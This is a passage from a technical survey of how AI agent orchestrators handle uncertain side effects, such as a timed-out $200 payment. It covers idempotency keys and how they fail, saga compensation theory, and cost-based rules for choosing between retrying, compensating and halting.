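Treat replied in Brave New Geek's *You Cannot Have Exactly Once Delivery Redux*, which praises the work and objects mainly to the word "delivery". Treat still considers exactly-once delivery by the transport impossible, but accepts that Kafka achieves exactly-once processing at the application level in a closed system, where every component takes part in the transaction.

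The two sides agree about most of the facts. Treat holds that no transport can guarantee that a message crosses the network exactly once. Confluent's design doesn't need that guarantee, because it lets messages cross several times and discards the extras. Brooker (2014) had already argued in *Exactly-Once Delivery May Not Be What You Want* that exactly-once delivery is hard to get and that engineers don't want it anyway.

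One disagreement was about theory. Jay Kreps, one of Kafka's creators, compared Kafka's exactly-once feature to atomic broadcast, in which all working processes receive the same messages in the same order, and answered critics who called that impossible. The Paper Trail's *Exactly-once or not, atomic broadcast is still impossible in Kafka* (2017) is positive about the feature but argues that atomic broadcast remains impossible. Atomic broadcast is equivalent to consensus, so the Fischer, Lynch and Paterson theorem applies to it too. Garret (2024), a computer scientist who has built network hardware, still questioned the claim that exactly-once delivery is impossible.

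None of this helps an orchestrator much if the bank is outside the closed system. Both Treat and Confluent exclude that case unless the outside service offers its own protection.

### Idempotent operations and idempotency keys

The simplest protection is to phrase the request so that repeating it does no harm. Treat's example is a friend driving to pick you up. If you text turn-by-turn directions and one message arrives twice, your friend gets lost. If you text your location instead, a second copy changes nothing. Similarly, "set invoice 4417 to approved" is idempotent, while "pay this supplier $200" is not.

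Li cites Pat Helland's 2012 article *Idempotence Is Not a Medical Condition*, a standard reference on this subject, to support putting the remedies in the service's interface instead of in the client. Li lists three remedies: idempotency keys, conditional writes and a way to query an operation's status. A conditional write, such as "pay invoice 4417 if it is unpaid", goes through only if its condition still holds. If two such requests arrive, the service carries out the first and refuses the second. Similarly, each write in Swallow, a storage system that Saltzer and colleagues describe, named an object and a version, which was enough to identify a duplicate.

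For operations that have no natural condition, an idempotency key lets the service recognise a repeat. Li's simulated billing service, which follows the rules of the payments company Stripe, returns the original charge when a request repeats a key with the same details, and refuses the request if the details differ.

### Checking cannot be enough, and a key can

Li proves that checking whether the payment went through, and paying again only if it didn't, cannot always work. Many engineers would try this approach first, and it requires less of the service.

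Suppose a payment request times out at time *t*₀ and the service doesn't support keys. The request never executes in the *absent* world, and executes δ seconds after the timeout in the *late* world. The list of payments is λ seconds out of date. The orchestrator may follow any policy whose actions depend only on what it observes.

Li's first proposition is that if the policy always completes the job within *T* seconds in the absent world, then it always creates a duplicate in the late world when δ is greater than *T* + λ. The proof is short:

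1. In the absent world, only a second request can pay the supplier, so the policy sends one by *t*₀ + *T*.
2. In the late world, the original request has not executed by then, so every check has returned the same result as in the absent world.
3. Since the observations are the same, the policy sends the second request in the late world too.
4. The original request then executes as well, and the supplier gets $400.

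An orchestrator that checks the list every minute for ten minutes before paying again will therefore pay twice if the original request takes eleven minutes and the list is up to date. More frequent checks don't help, and neither does a more capable model, because there is nothing yet to find. (The λ in the condition is a safety margin. A delay longer than *T* is already enough, since no list can show a payment that hasn't happened.)

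The same reasoning applies to a policy that only sometimes pays again. If it pays again within *T* seconds with probability *p*, then in the absent world the supplier is still unpaid after *T* seconds with probability 1 − *p*. In a sufficiently late world, the policy pays twice with probability *p*, so lowering one error rate raises the other by the same amount.

Mansoor and colleagues, whose software checks before it retries, say that without keys, duplicates can still occur in "a small window". Li's result shows that this window is as long as the longest time a request can stay in flight, so it may not be small.

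There are several ways around the proposition, each of which breaks one of its assumptions. An orchestrator can halt, giving up on completing the job. It can ask a person who can see requests waiting inside the bank, which gives it an observation that differs between the two worlds. A fence or a reliable cancellation makes the late world impossible. And if the service guarantees that no request stays in flight for more than Δ seconds after the timeout, the orchestrator can wait until *t*₀ + Δ + λ and then check. If Δ is 90 seconds and the list runs 30 seconds behind, a check two minutes after the timeout is conclusive. Li notes that few services document such a limit.

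Li's second proposition covers a service that executes each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. If a caller keeps sending the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement, it produces exactly one effect in all five of the hidden outcomes that Li distinguishes. Every copy of the request carries the same key, including any that are still in flight or that the network delivered twice, so at most one has an effect. At least one does, because the caller doesn't stop until it receives an acknowledgement.

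This is consistent with the Two Generals result, which limits what the parties can know by a given time. The orchestrator may keep sending for hours without learning whether the bank has paid, but the bank will still pay at most once. The "at least once" guarantee holds only if the network and the service eventually recover. If they never do, the orchestrator never stops sending, and the payment may never happen.

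The key also prevents duplicates only at the service that enforces it. In the invoice job, a key on the payment doesn't prevent a duplicate receipt, because the receipt goes through an email server and needs its own key. If the email server doesn't accept keys, the first proposition still applies to the receipt.

### When a retry is justified

Liu and colleagues turn these results into a rule for judging a single decision. Let *a* be the proposed retry, including the key it carries, if any. Let *o* be what the caller has observed, and *c* the tool contract, meaning what the service guarantees. *W*(*o*, *c*) is the set of possible worlds that fit both. The retry is justified if

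ProtectedReplay(*a*, *c*) ∨ ∀*w* ∈ *W*(*o*, *c*): Terminal(*w*) ∧ EffectFree(*w*)

The part before the "or" sign (∨) is true if the retry carries an unexpired key that the service enforces for the same operation with the same details. The part after it requires that, in *every* world that fits the evidence, the original attempt has ended, has had no effect, and cannot take effect later. If no world fits, the evidence or the contract is wrong, and the caller shouldn't treat the contradiction as permission to retry.

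Applied to the $200 payment, the rule gives these answers:

| What the orchestrator has | Is paying again justified? |
|---|---|
| A timeout and nothing else | No |
| An empty list of recent payments | No, since the request may be in flight or the list out of date |
| An empty list, read after the service's guaranteed time limit and the list's delay have both passed | Yes |
| A final refusal, such as an invalid account number | Yes, though the details need correcting first |
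| A confirmed fence and a complete check that finds no payment, accepted or queued | Yes |
| The original key, still valid, with the same details | Yes, whatever happened to the first request |
| A new key | No, unless other evidence rules out the first request |

Under the rule, whether a decision is justified does not depend on its result, so paying again after a timeout alone is unjustified even if the first request turns out to have failed.

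The rule is also strict. It forbids an unprotected retry whenever the first request might still be in flight, whether the chance is one in a million or 50%, and regardless of how much harm a duplicate would do. That makes it a good definition of a *provably* safe retry, but someone deciding whether to resend a routine notification may reasonably accept a weaker guarantee.

### How keys fail

Each condition in the second proposition can fail in practice, and the resulting duplicate may look to the caller like a successful retry.

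Services don't usually keep keys forever. Birrell and Nelson suggest that a server can discard its record of an idle caller after about five minutes, once there is no danger that an old request will arrive again. Under the contract in Liu and colleagues' tests, keys last 24 hours. That is long enough for a network fault, but a person may take longer to respond. If an orchestrator halts on Friday evening and a person approves the retry on Monday, the bank may treat Friday's key as new and pay again.

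Liskov, Shrira and Wroclawski describe a safer approach that uses roughly synchronized clocks to detect duplicates even when the receiver has no stored record of the sender. The receiver refuses any message with a timestamp older than the records it still holds, so it doesn't execute a very late copy again. However, it may also refuse a genuine request that was delayed. If a clock drifts too far, the method performs worse but remains correct. A payment service that deletes keys after a day could likewise refuse requests created more than a day earlier, as long as a retry keeps the creation time of the original.

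A caller may change the key when it retries. Li found agents that added "-retry1" to the original key, which makes the service treat the retry as a separate payment.

A caller may also add the key too late. If the first request had no key, adding one to the second doesn't link them, so both can execute. The key has to be on the first attempt. This matters most when the network delivers a request twice, because no error prompts the caller to add a key.

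Even a correct key can fail if the service checks it carelessly. Retinraj (2026), in *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, models a service that looks for a completed payment under the same key when a request arrives, but doesn't reserve the key while the request waits. With invented times, the failure goes like this:

| Time | First request | Retry with the same key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Arrives, passes the check and waits in a queue | |
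| 60 seconds | Still waiting | Arrives and passes the check, because no payment exists yet |
| 61 seconds | Still waiting | Pays $200 |
| 90 seconds | Pays $200 without a second check | |

The caller has done everything right here, and the supplier still gets $400. To prevent this, the service must check for the key and reserve it in one indivisible step. If the retry arrives while the first request is pending, the service will find the key taken and can make the retry wait for the first request's result. A test for this flaw needs to send the second copy while the first is still pending. If it waits for the first payment to finish, the service will correctly block the repeat and the test will miss the flaw.

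Reserving the key creates a smaller problem. If the service crashes after reserving the key but before paying, every retry may find the key taken and no payment made. When the service restarts, it has to finish or release such reservations, and to do that safely it must find out whether the payment happened. If it pays through another company, it has the same problem with that company that the orchestrator had with the service, so it needs a key that the other company enforces.

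### A caller that decides again

Ordinary retry code resends a stored request unchanged, but a language model repeating a tool call generates a new request. It may write the supplier's name differently, change the payment note, or split the payment in two. Stripe rejects a request that reuses an idempotency key with different details. This prevents a duplicate, but the agent may try to fix the resulting error by making up a new key.

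Kafka's developers ran into a milder version of this problem. Confluent notes that if a program consults an outside service whose answers change, two runs on the same input can produce different results. For such programs, exactly-once means only that some legal combination of those answers could have produced the output. That may be acceptable for a count or a summary, but it is too weak for a payment if the first run's choice has already reached the bank. If the first run pays from the euro account and the second rereads the instructions and pays from the dollar account, the payment is made twice, even though either one alone would have been a legal output.

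So a model's decision must be saved before anyone acts on it. If the harness stores the finished tool call with its key, it can resend that exact call without asking the model again. If the details were wrong, the model can propose a new action, but the old one has to be resolved first.

A replacement subagent makes this harder because it starts without the old call or its key. Kafka has a similar problem. As yazeed1s points out in *Exactly-Once Is a Lie*, if a program that sends messages crashes and comes back with a new identity, Kafka can no longer match its repeats to the originals. Kafka's transactions address this with an identifier that the developer chooses and that stays the same across restarts. Birrell and Nelson instead made each restart count as a new caller, which suited their aim of not mistaking new calls for old ones. An orchestrator that replaces a subagent needs the replacement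 to count as the same caller, at least for the payment it has already requested.

### Choosing what to derive a key from

Mansoor and colleagues give a formula for keys in their tool wrapper:

*k* = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

A hash turns its inputs into a fixed-length code, and the same inputs always give the same code. The payload is the content of the request, and a timestamp bucket is a block of time, such as 10:00 to 10:05. The algorithm receives the key once and reuses it on every attempt, so the key works as intended within a single wrapped call.

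The weakness is that recomputing the key can change it. A replacement subagent has a different agent_id, so it gets a different key for the same payment. The original subagent also gets a different key if it recomputes in a later time bucket. With five-minute buckets, a key computed at 10:04:30 differs from one computed for the same request at 10:05:30. If requests start at random times and the subagent recomputes the key 60 seconds later, the key changes 20% of the time.

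One-hour buckets would cut that to under 2%, but they make omitted payments more likely. If the same agent intends two identical payments within the hour, say two $200 top-ups to one account, both get the same key and the service performs only one. No bucket width prevents both duplicates and omissions. Leaving the agent and the time out of the key would fix the recomputation problem, but the service would then skip any intentional repeat of a payment for as long as it keeps the key.

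An alternative is to derive the key only from the arguments that identify the intended effect, such as the supplier and the invoice number. The machine-readable contracts in Li's simulation list these fields for each tool. Any subagent with the invoice can then work out the same key without receiving anything from the previous subagent. But somebody has to choose the fields well. They should include the invoice number, since a supplier may send two invoices for $200, and exclude the payment note, since a model may reword it.

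A key can also come from an action's position in the workflow, for example "job 81, step 3". Birrell and Nelson's earlier sequence numbers similarly identify a call by its order rather than its content. Two identical payments at different steps get different keys, and rewording a request doesn't change its key. But an agent's workflow may change. If the orchestrator makes a new plan after a timeout and the payment moves from step 3 to step 4, the payment gets a new key. If a different payment moves into step 3, it gets a key that the service has already used. A service that compares payment details will refuse it, but one that doesn't may return the old success message and never make the new payment.

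| Event | Mansoor and colleagues' formula, recomputed | Key from supplier and invoice number | Key from job and step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry falls in a later time bucket | New key, possible duplicate | Same key | Same key |
| Replacement subagent takes over | New key, possible duplicate | Same key | Same key, if it receives the job and step numbers |
| Model rewords the payment note | New key, possible duplicate | Same key | Same key |
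| Two instalments are due on one invoice | Same key if the agent, content and bucket match, possible omission | Same key, possible omission | Different keys |
| Orchestrator changes its plan | Same key if the agent, content and bucket match | Same key | Key may change |
| Someone starts a second job for the same invoice | New key if the agent or bucket differs, possible duplicate | Same key | New key, possible duplicate |

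For most side effects with a natural identifier, it looks safer to build the key from that identifier and add a counter for deliberate repeats. The first instalment on invoice 4417 could have the key "invoice-4417-payment-1" and the second "invoice-4417-payment-2". Only the orchestrator or a person should be able to raise the counter, because a subagent that raises it after a timeout creates a new key for the same action, just as adding "-retry1" would. For actions without a natural identifier, such as posting an announcement, the orchestrator can create a random key when it decides on the action. It has to save that key before launching the subagent and give the same key to any replacement.

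Having the harness attach the key is also better than having the model copy it. Li suggests a harness that fixes one key per intended action and overwrites any key the model supplies on a retry. The harness still needs a way to match differently worded calls that have the same purpose, and Saltzer and colleagues' argument applies again here. If the orchestrator labels each subtask with its intended effect, the harness can match calls by that label. Otherwise it has to infer the match from the text of the calls, and a wrong inference causes either a second payment or a missing one.

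## What the theory of compensation guarantees

Idempotency keys let an orchestrator finish a job without paying twice. They don't help if the job can't be finished, for example because the accounting system rejects an invoice that the bank has already paid. The orchestrator then has to undo the payment. The standard theory of how to do this comes from database research.

### Sagas

Long database transactions hold on to records for as long as they run, which delays many shorter transactions. To avoid this, *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting a long transaction into a sequence of small ones, called a saga. Each small transaction makes its changes permanent as soon as it ends. If the saga can't finish, the database runs compensating transactions to make up for the small transactions that already have.

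Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, give a formal version. A saga has steps T₁ to Tₙ, and every step except the last has a compensation, C₁ to Cₙ₋₁. They prove that only two kinds of history are possible. In one, every step succeeds in order:

T₁ T₂ … Tₙ

In the other, the saga stops after some step *k*, and the compensations run in reverse order:

T₁ T₂ … Tₖ Cₖ … C₂ C₁

The last step has no compensation because the saga counts as complete once that step succeeds. A step that fails doesn't need compensation either, because each step is a transaction and leaves no changes behind when it fails.

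The invoice job could be a saga of four steps:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Reserve $200 in the department's budget | Release the reservation |
| T₂ | Pay the supplier $200 | Get the $200 refunded |
| T₃ | Post the payment to the accounts | Post a reversing entry |
| T₄ | Email the receipt | None |

Suppose the accounting system rejects T₃ because someone has blocked the supplier's record. In backward recovery, the orchestrator gets the payment refunded and then releases the budget, so the full history is T₁ T₂ C₂ C₁. In forward recovery, it gets the record unblocked, repeats T₃ and carries on to the receipt.

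A savepoint combines the two. *Beyond the saga pattern* (Friedrichsen, 2024), which quotes the 1987 paper at length, explains that a savepoint is a stored copy of the running program's state. After a failure, the system compensates only for the steps since the last savepoint and restarts from there. With a savepoint after T₂, the orchestrator tries T₃ again. If the only savepoint is after T₁, it has to get the $200 refunded and then pay it again. If every step is sure to succeed eventually, the system can always go forward and needs no compensations. That may be the case when a server is down for ten minutes, but not when a supplier's bank account has closed.

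Sagas give weaker guarantees than a single large transaction, but they are often much faster. Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems*, compared the two in a simulated bicycle shop. When payment took one second and 20 workers competed for popular models, sagas completed 15.9 orders per second and single transactions only 2.0. With one worker and no delay, single transactions were faster, at 43.7 orders per second to 24.0, because they save their changes once per order instead of four times. Single transactions look even less suitable for subagents, which may spend minutes on a step. They would also require the bank to keep its records locked while it waited, which Stonebraker and colleagues don't expect outside services to offer soon.

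### What the guarantee assumes

The original sagas ran inside one database and, as Friedrichsen notes, handled only crashes. The database's log shows which steps finished. The formal version depends on knowing this, because C₂ can begin only after T₂ has committed (made its changes permanent). It has no rule for a step that may or may not have committed.

It also requires that when a saga aborts, the compensation for every finished step commits. This is an axiom of the model, so the proof provides no way to make a refund succeed. Garcia-Molina and Salem recognised that if a compensation fails because of a bug, it will probably fail the same way next time, and the system then can't finish the saga or abandon it. They suggested keeping a second version of the code in reserve, or having a programmer correct the error by hand. Friedrichsen adds that repeating a compensation overcomes only temporary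 technical faults, so it won't help if the supplier refuses to return the money.

Other people and programs may also see the result of each step before the saga finishes. In the example, the supplier can see and spend the $200 before the accounting system rejects T₃.

Compensation theory assumes that each step happens completely or not at all. In a guide for its own engineers, the computer company Oxide warns that its software doesn't run the undo action of a step that failed, and calls this one of the most common traps. If an orchestrator treats "pay these three invoices" as one step and the subagent fails on the third, the first two payments stay in place. Oxide's remedy is to attach the undo action to an empty step placed just before the real one. The undo then runs even if the real step fails halfway, but it has to handle payments that never happened.

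### Compensating for a step that may not have happened

Now suppose T₂, the payment, times out and the orchestrator abandons the job. If it treats the timeout as a failure, it skips the refund, and a payment that went through stays in place. If it assumes success, it may try to refund a payment that never happened.

Seata, an open-source framework for transactions that span several services, names two of the resulting problems. One is the *empty rollback*, the cancellation of something that never happened. The harm depends on how the compensation is worded. "Refund payment 81" changes nothing if there is no such payment. But "Add one bicycle back to stock" adds a nonexistent bicycle to the shop's records if no order ever took one out.

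Seata uses the term *hanging* for an original request that arrives after its cancellation. When the bank finds no payment to refund, the orchestrator releases the budget and records the job as undone. If the payment then goes through, the supplier has the $200 and nobody has a reason to look for it.

One remedy is to settle the outcome of the step before compensating. Oxide's guide tells engineers to repeat a request that timed out until they know its result. *Distributed Sagas* (McCaffrey, 2017) has a similar rule for a travel booking. If the log shows that the flight booking started but not that it ended, the coordinator sends the booking again, waits for the confirmation, and then cancels the flight. This works only if the booking request is idempotent. If the first request never arrived, the coordinator books a seat only to cancel it. That may be fine where cancellation is free, but it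 is a poor way to handle a payment and makes no sense for an email.

Another is to design compensations that are safe when there is nothing to undo. According to Bogard's *Life Beyond Distributed Transactions*, a compensating request must be idempotent and commutative, and it cannot abort. Commutative here means that cancelling and then paying has the same result as paying and then cancelling. An ordinary refund request isn't commutative, because a refund that arrives before the payment does nothing to stop it.

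Seata passes it by leaving a marker that blocks a late original:

1. The service keeps a table in which each action has one row, and no two rows can have the same identifier.
2. When an action arrives, the service adds its row and performs the action in one indivisible step.
3. When a cancellation arrives, the service looks for the row. If it finds one, it undoes the action, unless it has already done so. If it finds none, it adds a row marked "suspended" and undoes nothing.
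4. If the original action arrives later, the service can't add a row for it, because the identifier is already in use, and so rejects the action.

This implements a cancellation in which whichever request arrives first takes precedence. The service must keep the marker for longer than any request can stay in flight. The feature is off by default in the version that introduced it, so a developer has to know about the problem to get the protection.

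Seata uses the marker in a scheme where each service first reserves what it needs and later confirms or releases the reservation. Compensation then means releasing a hold on $200, for example, which is usually easier than getting $200 back. Without the marker, a late reservation can tie up the money with nothing left to release it.

All of this depends on the service, because an orchestrator can't add a marker to somebody else's bank. If the bank offers neither a marker nor another reliable way to cancel, the orchestrator needs the same evidence before recording the job as undone that it would need before an unprotected retry.

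### The point of no return

Some steps cannot be compensated. Stonebraker and colleagues give the example of a machine dispensing money from a cash drawer. They conclude that such a step has to come last, and that a job with several irreversible steps should be split into several jobs, each ending with one irreversible step.

A more flexible rule uses a *pivot*, the step after which a saga can only go forward. Every step before the pivot needs a compensation, and the orchestrator must be able to repeat every step after it until that step succeeds. According to arc42's *saga pattern*, an entry in a reference work on software architecture, a payout or an email should be the pivot or a repeatable step after it, because nobody can retract it.

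By this standard, the invoice saga above is badly ordered because it pays the supplier before finding out whether the accounting system will accept the invoice. A better order is to reserve the budget, post the invoice to the accounts as pending, pay the supplier, and then email the receipt. If the bank refuses the payment, the orchestrator reverses two internal records, and no money has moved. Once the payment succeeds, only the receipt is left to send.

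Chrysanthis and Ramamritham describe a variant of the saga in which some steps are not vital, so the saga can complete without them. For example, a failure to send a receipt shouldn't cause a refund. They also describe ways to delay irreversible actions until the whole saga commits. In an AI system, this could mean that a subagent drafts an email but only the orchestrator can send it, after everything else has succeeded.

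Even when the irreversible step comes after the reversible ones, its outcome can be unknown. If the payment is the pivot and it times out, the orchestrator can't tell whether the supplier was paid. Reversing the two internal records would be wrong if the payment went through, and sending the receipt would be wrong if it didn't. With a good order, only one step can create this problem, so that step most needs an idempotency key or a reliable status check.

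An irreversible step can also prevent users from rerunning a failed saga, as Oxide found. In one of its sagas, the first step had no undo and removed the user's ability to start the saga. When the saga later failed, the software undid the second step, and nobody could ever redo it. When a disk deletion fails, Oxide's compensation now marks the disk as faulty instead of restoring its earlier state, which may be impossible if some of its storage is already gone. The user can then delete the faulty disk by running the saga again.

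### Restoring a state and erasing a history

In a passage that Friedrichsen quotes, Garcia-Molina and Salem write that a compensation undoes a step "from a semantic point of view" but may leave the database in a different state from before. They suggest compensating for a mistaken letter by sending a second one that explains the problem, and for a mistaken cheque by asking the bank to stop payment.

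Whether that is good enough depends on what went wrong. Refunding a double payment restores the right balance, but the account was $200 short in the meantime, which may have caused an overdraft fee or made another payment fail. The bank statement also shows three transactions instead of one. An email is harder to repair, because the recipient may already have acted on it and may never read the correction.

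Zhu and colleagues check the history of effects as well as the final state, since a correct final state can hide an extra irreversible action. They also warn against treating a successful "delete" as proof that an action was reversible, because deleting the record of a notification, for example, doesn't retract the notification.

Pat Helland and Dave Campbell, whom Friedrichsen also quotes, accept this as a normal part of running several computers that don't share all their information. Each computer acts on the information it has, so its actions are guesses, and some of them will later require an apology. This view is reasonable for a double booking or a late delivery, but less reassuring when confidential data has been sent to the wrong person.

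### When other agents have built on the step

Each step of a saga is visible as soon as it ends, so other agents may use its result before the orchestrator undoes it. Restoring the old values can then overwrite their work. Suppose a shop has 100 bicycles and two orders each reserve one, leaving 98. If the first order fails and the software resets the stock to 100, it erases the second reservation. The compensation should add one bicycle instead, giving 99.

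Not every action has such a simple inverse. Stonebraker and colleagues give the example of an employee whose $1,000 salary rises to $1,105 after a 10% raise and then a separate $5 raise. If the 10% raise was a mistake, the right salary is $1,005, but cutting $1,105 by 10% gives $994.50. They also describe an update to everyone in a toy department. If somebody joins before the update is undone, the compensation must not change the new employee's record. It therefore needs a list of the records that the original step changed, and the safest time to save that list is when the step runs.

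They argue that additions and subtractions are always safe to back out, and that this covers electronic funds transfers. This seems too optimistic for the recipient's side. If the supplier has already spent the $200 and its account can't go below zero, nobody can take the money back out.

The hardest cases involve decisions based on the failed job's effects. Suppose the mistaken payment leaves $100 in the budget, and a second agent decides not to renew a $250 software licence because there isn't enough money. Refunding the payment restores the budget but doesn't renew the licence. Stonebraker and colleagues define a correct outcome as the one that would result from restoring everything to its state before the failed job and rerunning the other jobs, and they say that compensation alone doesn't guarantee this. Their proposed method restores an earlier copy of the database and replays the other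 work, but it doesn't cover calls to outside services.

An orchestrator can still limit the damage by undoing steps in the right order. Zhu and colleagues restrict compensating a step while an effect that depends on it exists or is pending. In the invoice case, if a second subagent has told the warehouse to expect goods because the supplier has been paid, the orchestrator should stop that subagent and correct its message before asking for the refund. Otherwise, new work may start to depend on the payment while the refund is under way.

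This requires a record of who used what. SagaLLM, a multi-agent system (Chang and Geng, 2025), keeps a graph of these dependencies and uses it to plan compensations. But such a graph can include only the dependencies that somebody recorded or inferred. If a subagent read the list of payments and mentioned one in a report, the only trace of that dependency may be a sentence in the report.

It is easier to stop other agents from using unconfirmed results in the first place. Oxide recommends that a saga create a resource in a state such as "Creating" and change the state to "Ready" in one of its last steps. Under this scheme, other sagas can delete the resource only when it is ready. An orchestrator could similarly mark a silent subagent's work as provisional and keep it from other subagents until it has confirmed the outcome. The drawback is that those subagents have to wait.

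### Whether to compensate at all

A compensation is itself a side effect, and after a silent failure the orchestrator has to request it without knowing what needs to be undone. Zhu and colleagues point out that a compensation needs its own permissions. Compensations are also hard to get right. Stonebraker and colleagues estimate from experience that 90% of an application is code for handling errors and crashes, and they write that few developers write sagas that handle a server crash correctly. On this view, an orchestrator that isn't sure what happened should halt, because halting at least adds no new side effects.

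People who favour compensation reply that stopping also does harm. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car. If it stops there, the customer has paid for a trip that can't go ahead. An unreleased budget reservation blocks other purchases, and the longer partial work stays in place, the more likely other agents are to build on it. Stonebraker and colleagues list four reasonable responses to an error, which are retrying, backing out, trying an alternative and handing the problem to a person, and say that doing nothing is never reasonable.

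The two positions overlap. Stonebraker and colleagues accept a halt that records the unresolved actions and gives them to a person as one possible response, and their case for automatic backout is strongest when the software knows which steps finished. For outside services, they mostly assume idempotent requests, and they too call for a person when neither a repeated request nor a query can establish the outcome. Compensating is therefore well supported when the orchestrator knows that a step happened and has a tested way to undo it, as with the flight and the hotel. The case is much weaker for a payment that timed out, unless the service can safely cancel a payment that never arrived.

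The theory gives no probabilities. If each compensation independently succeeds 99% of the time, a saga that has to undo five steps will undo all of them about 95% of the time, but the model doesn't show whether 99% is realistic for refunds and cancellations. The theory also takes the list of compensations as given. An AI agent that plans its own steps may have to work out how to undo each one, and it may choose badly or find nothing. If Perera and colleagues' software can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, which is wrong for a tool that sends email. Experiments are needed to measure how often agents notice that they need a compensation and how often they pick the right one.

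## How to choose between retrying, compensating and halting

When a payment times out, the orchestrator often has neither an idempotency key nor conclusive evidence of whether the payment went through. It then has to weigh the risk of paying twice against the risk of not paying at all.

### The cost threshold

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the $200 invoice payment times out. From past timeouts, the operator estimates a 60% chance that the payment never executed, 30% that it executed, and 10% that it is still pending. A missing payment costs $20 in late fees and staff time. A duplicate costs $200, because the supplier won't return the money.

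Let *p* be the probability that the first request has had no effect and never will. A request in flight therefore counts against retrying. Let *D* be the cost of a duplicate and *O* the cost of an omission. Paying again costs (1 − *p*) × *D* on average, and not paying costs *p* × *O*. Paying again is cheaper only if

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *O*)

Here the threshold is 200/220, or 0.909, and *p* is only 0.6. Paying again would cost $80 on average, and holding $12.

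The orchestrator then reads an accurate list of payments, and this one isn't on it. That rules out the 30% chance that the payment has executed, so *p* rises to 0.6/0.7, or 0.857. This is still too low, because the list can't show a payment in flight.

The answer changes if the supplier does return duplicate payments. Suppose that getting the money back costs $40 in all, including fees and staff time. The threshold falls to 40/60, or 0.667, and the retry passes. After the empty list, the average costs are:

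| Next move | Duplicate costs $200 | Duplicate costs $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay again now | $28.57 | $5.71 |
| Hold | $17.14 | $17.14 |
| Wait until no request can be in flight, check again, and pay if the payment is still missing | $5.00 | $5.00 |

The last row assumes that the bank guarantees a limit on how long a request can stay in flight, and that the delay costs $5. Waiting is then the cheapest choice in both columns. When a duplicate costs $40, however, the margin is only 71 cents, so paying again at once would be better if the delay cost $6.

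If the bank enforces an idempotency key, *D* and the threshold are both zero, so the orchestrator can resend the payment without reading the list. Even with a 1% chance that the bank has discarded the key, the expected cost of a duplicate is only $2 and the threshold is 0.091.

Without a key, the answer can depend on small differences in the estimates. After an accurate empty list, the rule is to pay again if "never executed" is more than *D*/*O* times as likely as "in flight". Here it is 6 times as likely, which is below the threshold of 10 for the $200 duplicate. If the operator had put the chance of a request in flight at 5% instead of 10%, the ratio would be 12, which is high enough to retry. Few operators are likely to know which figure is right, and an outage could change it. The decision is less sensitive in the $40 case, where paying again is better than holding as long as fewer than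 half of the refunds fail and leave the full $200 loss.

A similar rule applies to compensation when the orchestrator has abandoned the job and the payment should be undone. Let *q* be the probability that the payment exists when the compensation arrives, *W* the cost of compensating for a payment that never happened, and *S* the cost of leaving an unwanted payment in place. Ignoring the fee for the compensation itself, compensating is cheaper if *q* > *W* / (*W* + *S*). If a needless compensation takes $50 to correct and an unwanted payment costs $200, the threshold is 0.2. The orchestrator would compensate before reading the list, when *q* is 0.3, but not after finding the list empty. At that point, the only payment it might need to undo is one still in flight, and an ordinary refund request would arrive too early to stop it.

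### Which checks are worth making

Reading the list by itself saves nothing when a duplicate costs $200, because the orchestrator never pays again with or without it. Without the list, the orchestrator holds, at an average cost of $12. With it, the orchestrator finds the payment 30% of the time and holds the other 70% at a cost of $17.14, so the overall average is still $12. When a duplicate costs $40, an empty list changes the decision from holding to paying again, and the average cost falls from $12 to $4.

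Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, apply this principle to agents that act on stored information, such as a shipping address saved 60 days ago. A check has value only if its result could change what the agent does next. They prove that as the cost of an error rises, the best policy can move from acting without a check, to checking first, to declining without a check. Declining outright becomes best when a check is imperfect enough that even a good result would leave too much doubt. The invoice example has all three stages if reading the list costs $2:

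| Cost of a duplicate | Best average cost without the list | Average cost with the list | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $2.00, by paying again | $2.50 | Pay again without checking |
| $40 | $12.00, by holding | $6.00 | Check first |
| $200 | $12.00, by holding | $14.00 | Hold without checking |

A check that is worthless alone may be useful before another one. Suppose again that the list is free and a duplicate costs $200. Waiting out the in-flight limit costs $5 every time. Reading the list first makes the wait unnecessary in 30% of cases, which cuts the average cost to $3.50. Wang and colleagues' software looks two checks ahead when no single check is worth its cost. On 640 simulated test cases, it spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information. Neither policy allowed actions that the study's measure for this stage counted as harmful.

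An orchestrator may also have more unresolved actions than it can check. *Verify What Matters* (Tang and Zhan, 2026) covers how to spend a limited verification budget. *TwinCheck* (2026) describes that paper's approach as prioritizing checks where the estimated downstream harm is high. As Li points out, Tang and Zhan study checks made before an action, not after a failure, but the budget problem is much the same.

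Potential harm alone can be a poor guide, though, and it is better to rank checks by how much expected cost they remove. For example, the orchestrator may be able to check only one of two payments, where a duplicate would cost $200 for one and $40 for the other. Reading the list reduces the expected cost of the $40 case by $8 and that of the $200 case by nothing, so the payment with the smaller potential harm is the better one to check.

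In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of allocating checks in a simulation of agents making 20 tool calls per run. When the software ranked calls only by how likely they were to be wrong, 14.75% of runs had a harmful side effect. CASEL, which also weighs the consequences of an error and whether the action is reversible, cut the rate to 7.02% with the same amount of computation. Most of the gain came from matching the check to the action, by trying reversible changes in an isolated copy of the system and sending the most serious irreversible ones to a person. When only ordinary verification was available, the rate was 15.53%.

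Multiplying the probability of an error by its consequence did slightly better on harm, at 5.82%, but sent 45% more actions to people. Giving each run a fixed allowance of risk did worse than CASEL's default, at 11.82%, because runs that had used up their allowance checked low-risk actions near the end. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions about how well each check works, such as that verification leaves 42% of errors in place and human approval only 4%. The results help to compare the rules, but they don't predict how much harm any of them would prevent in real use.

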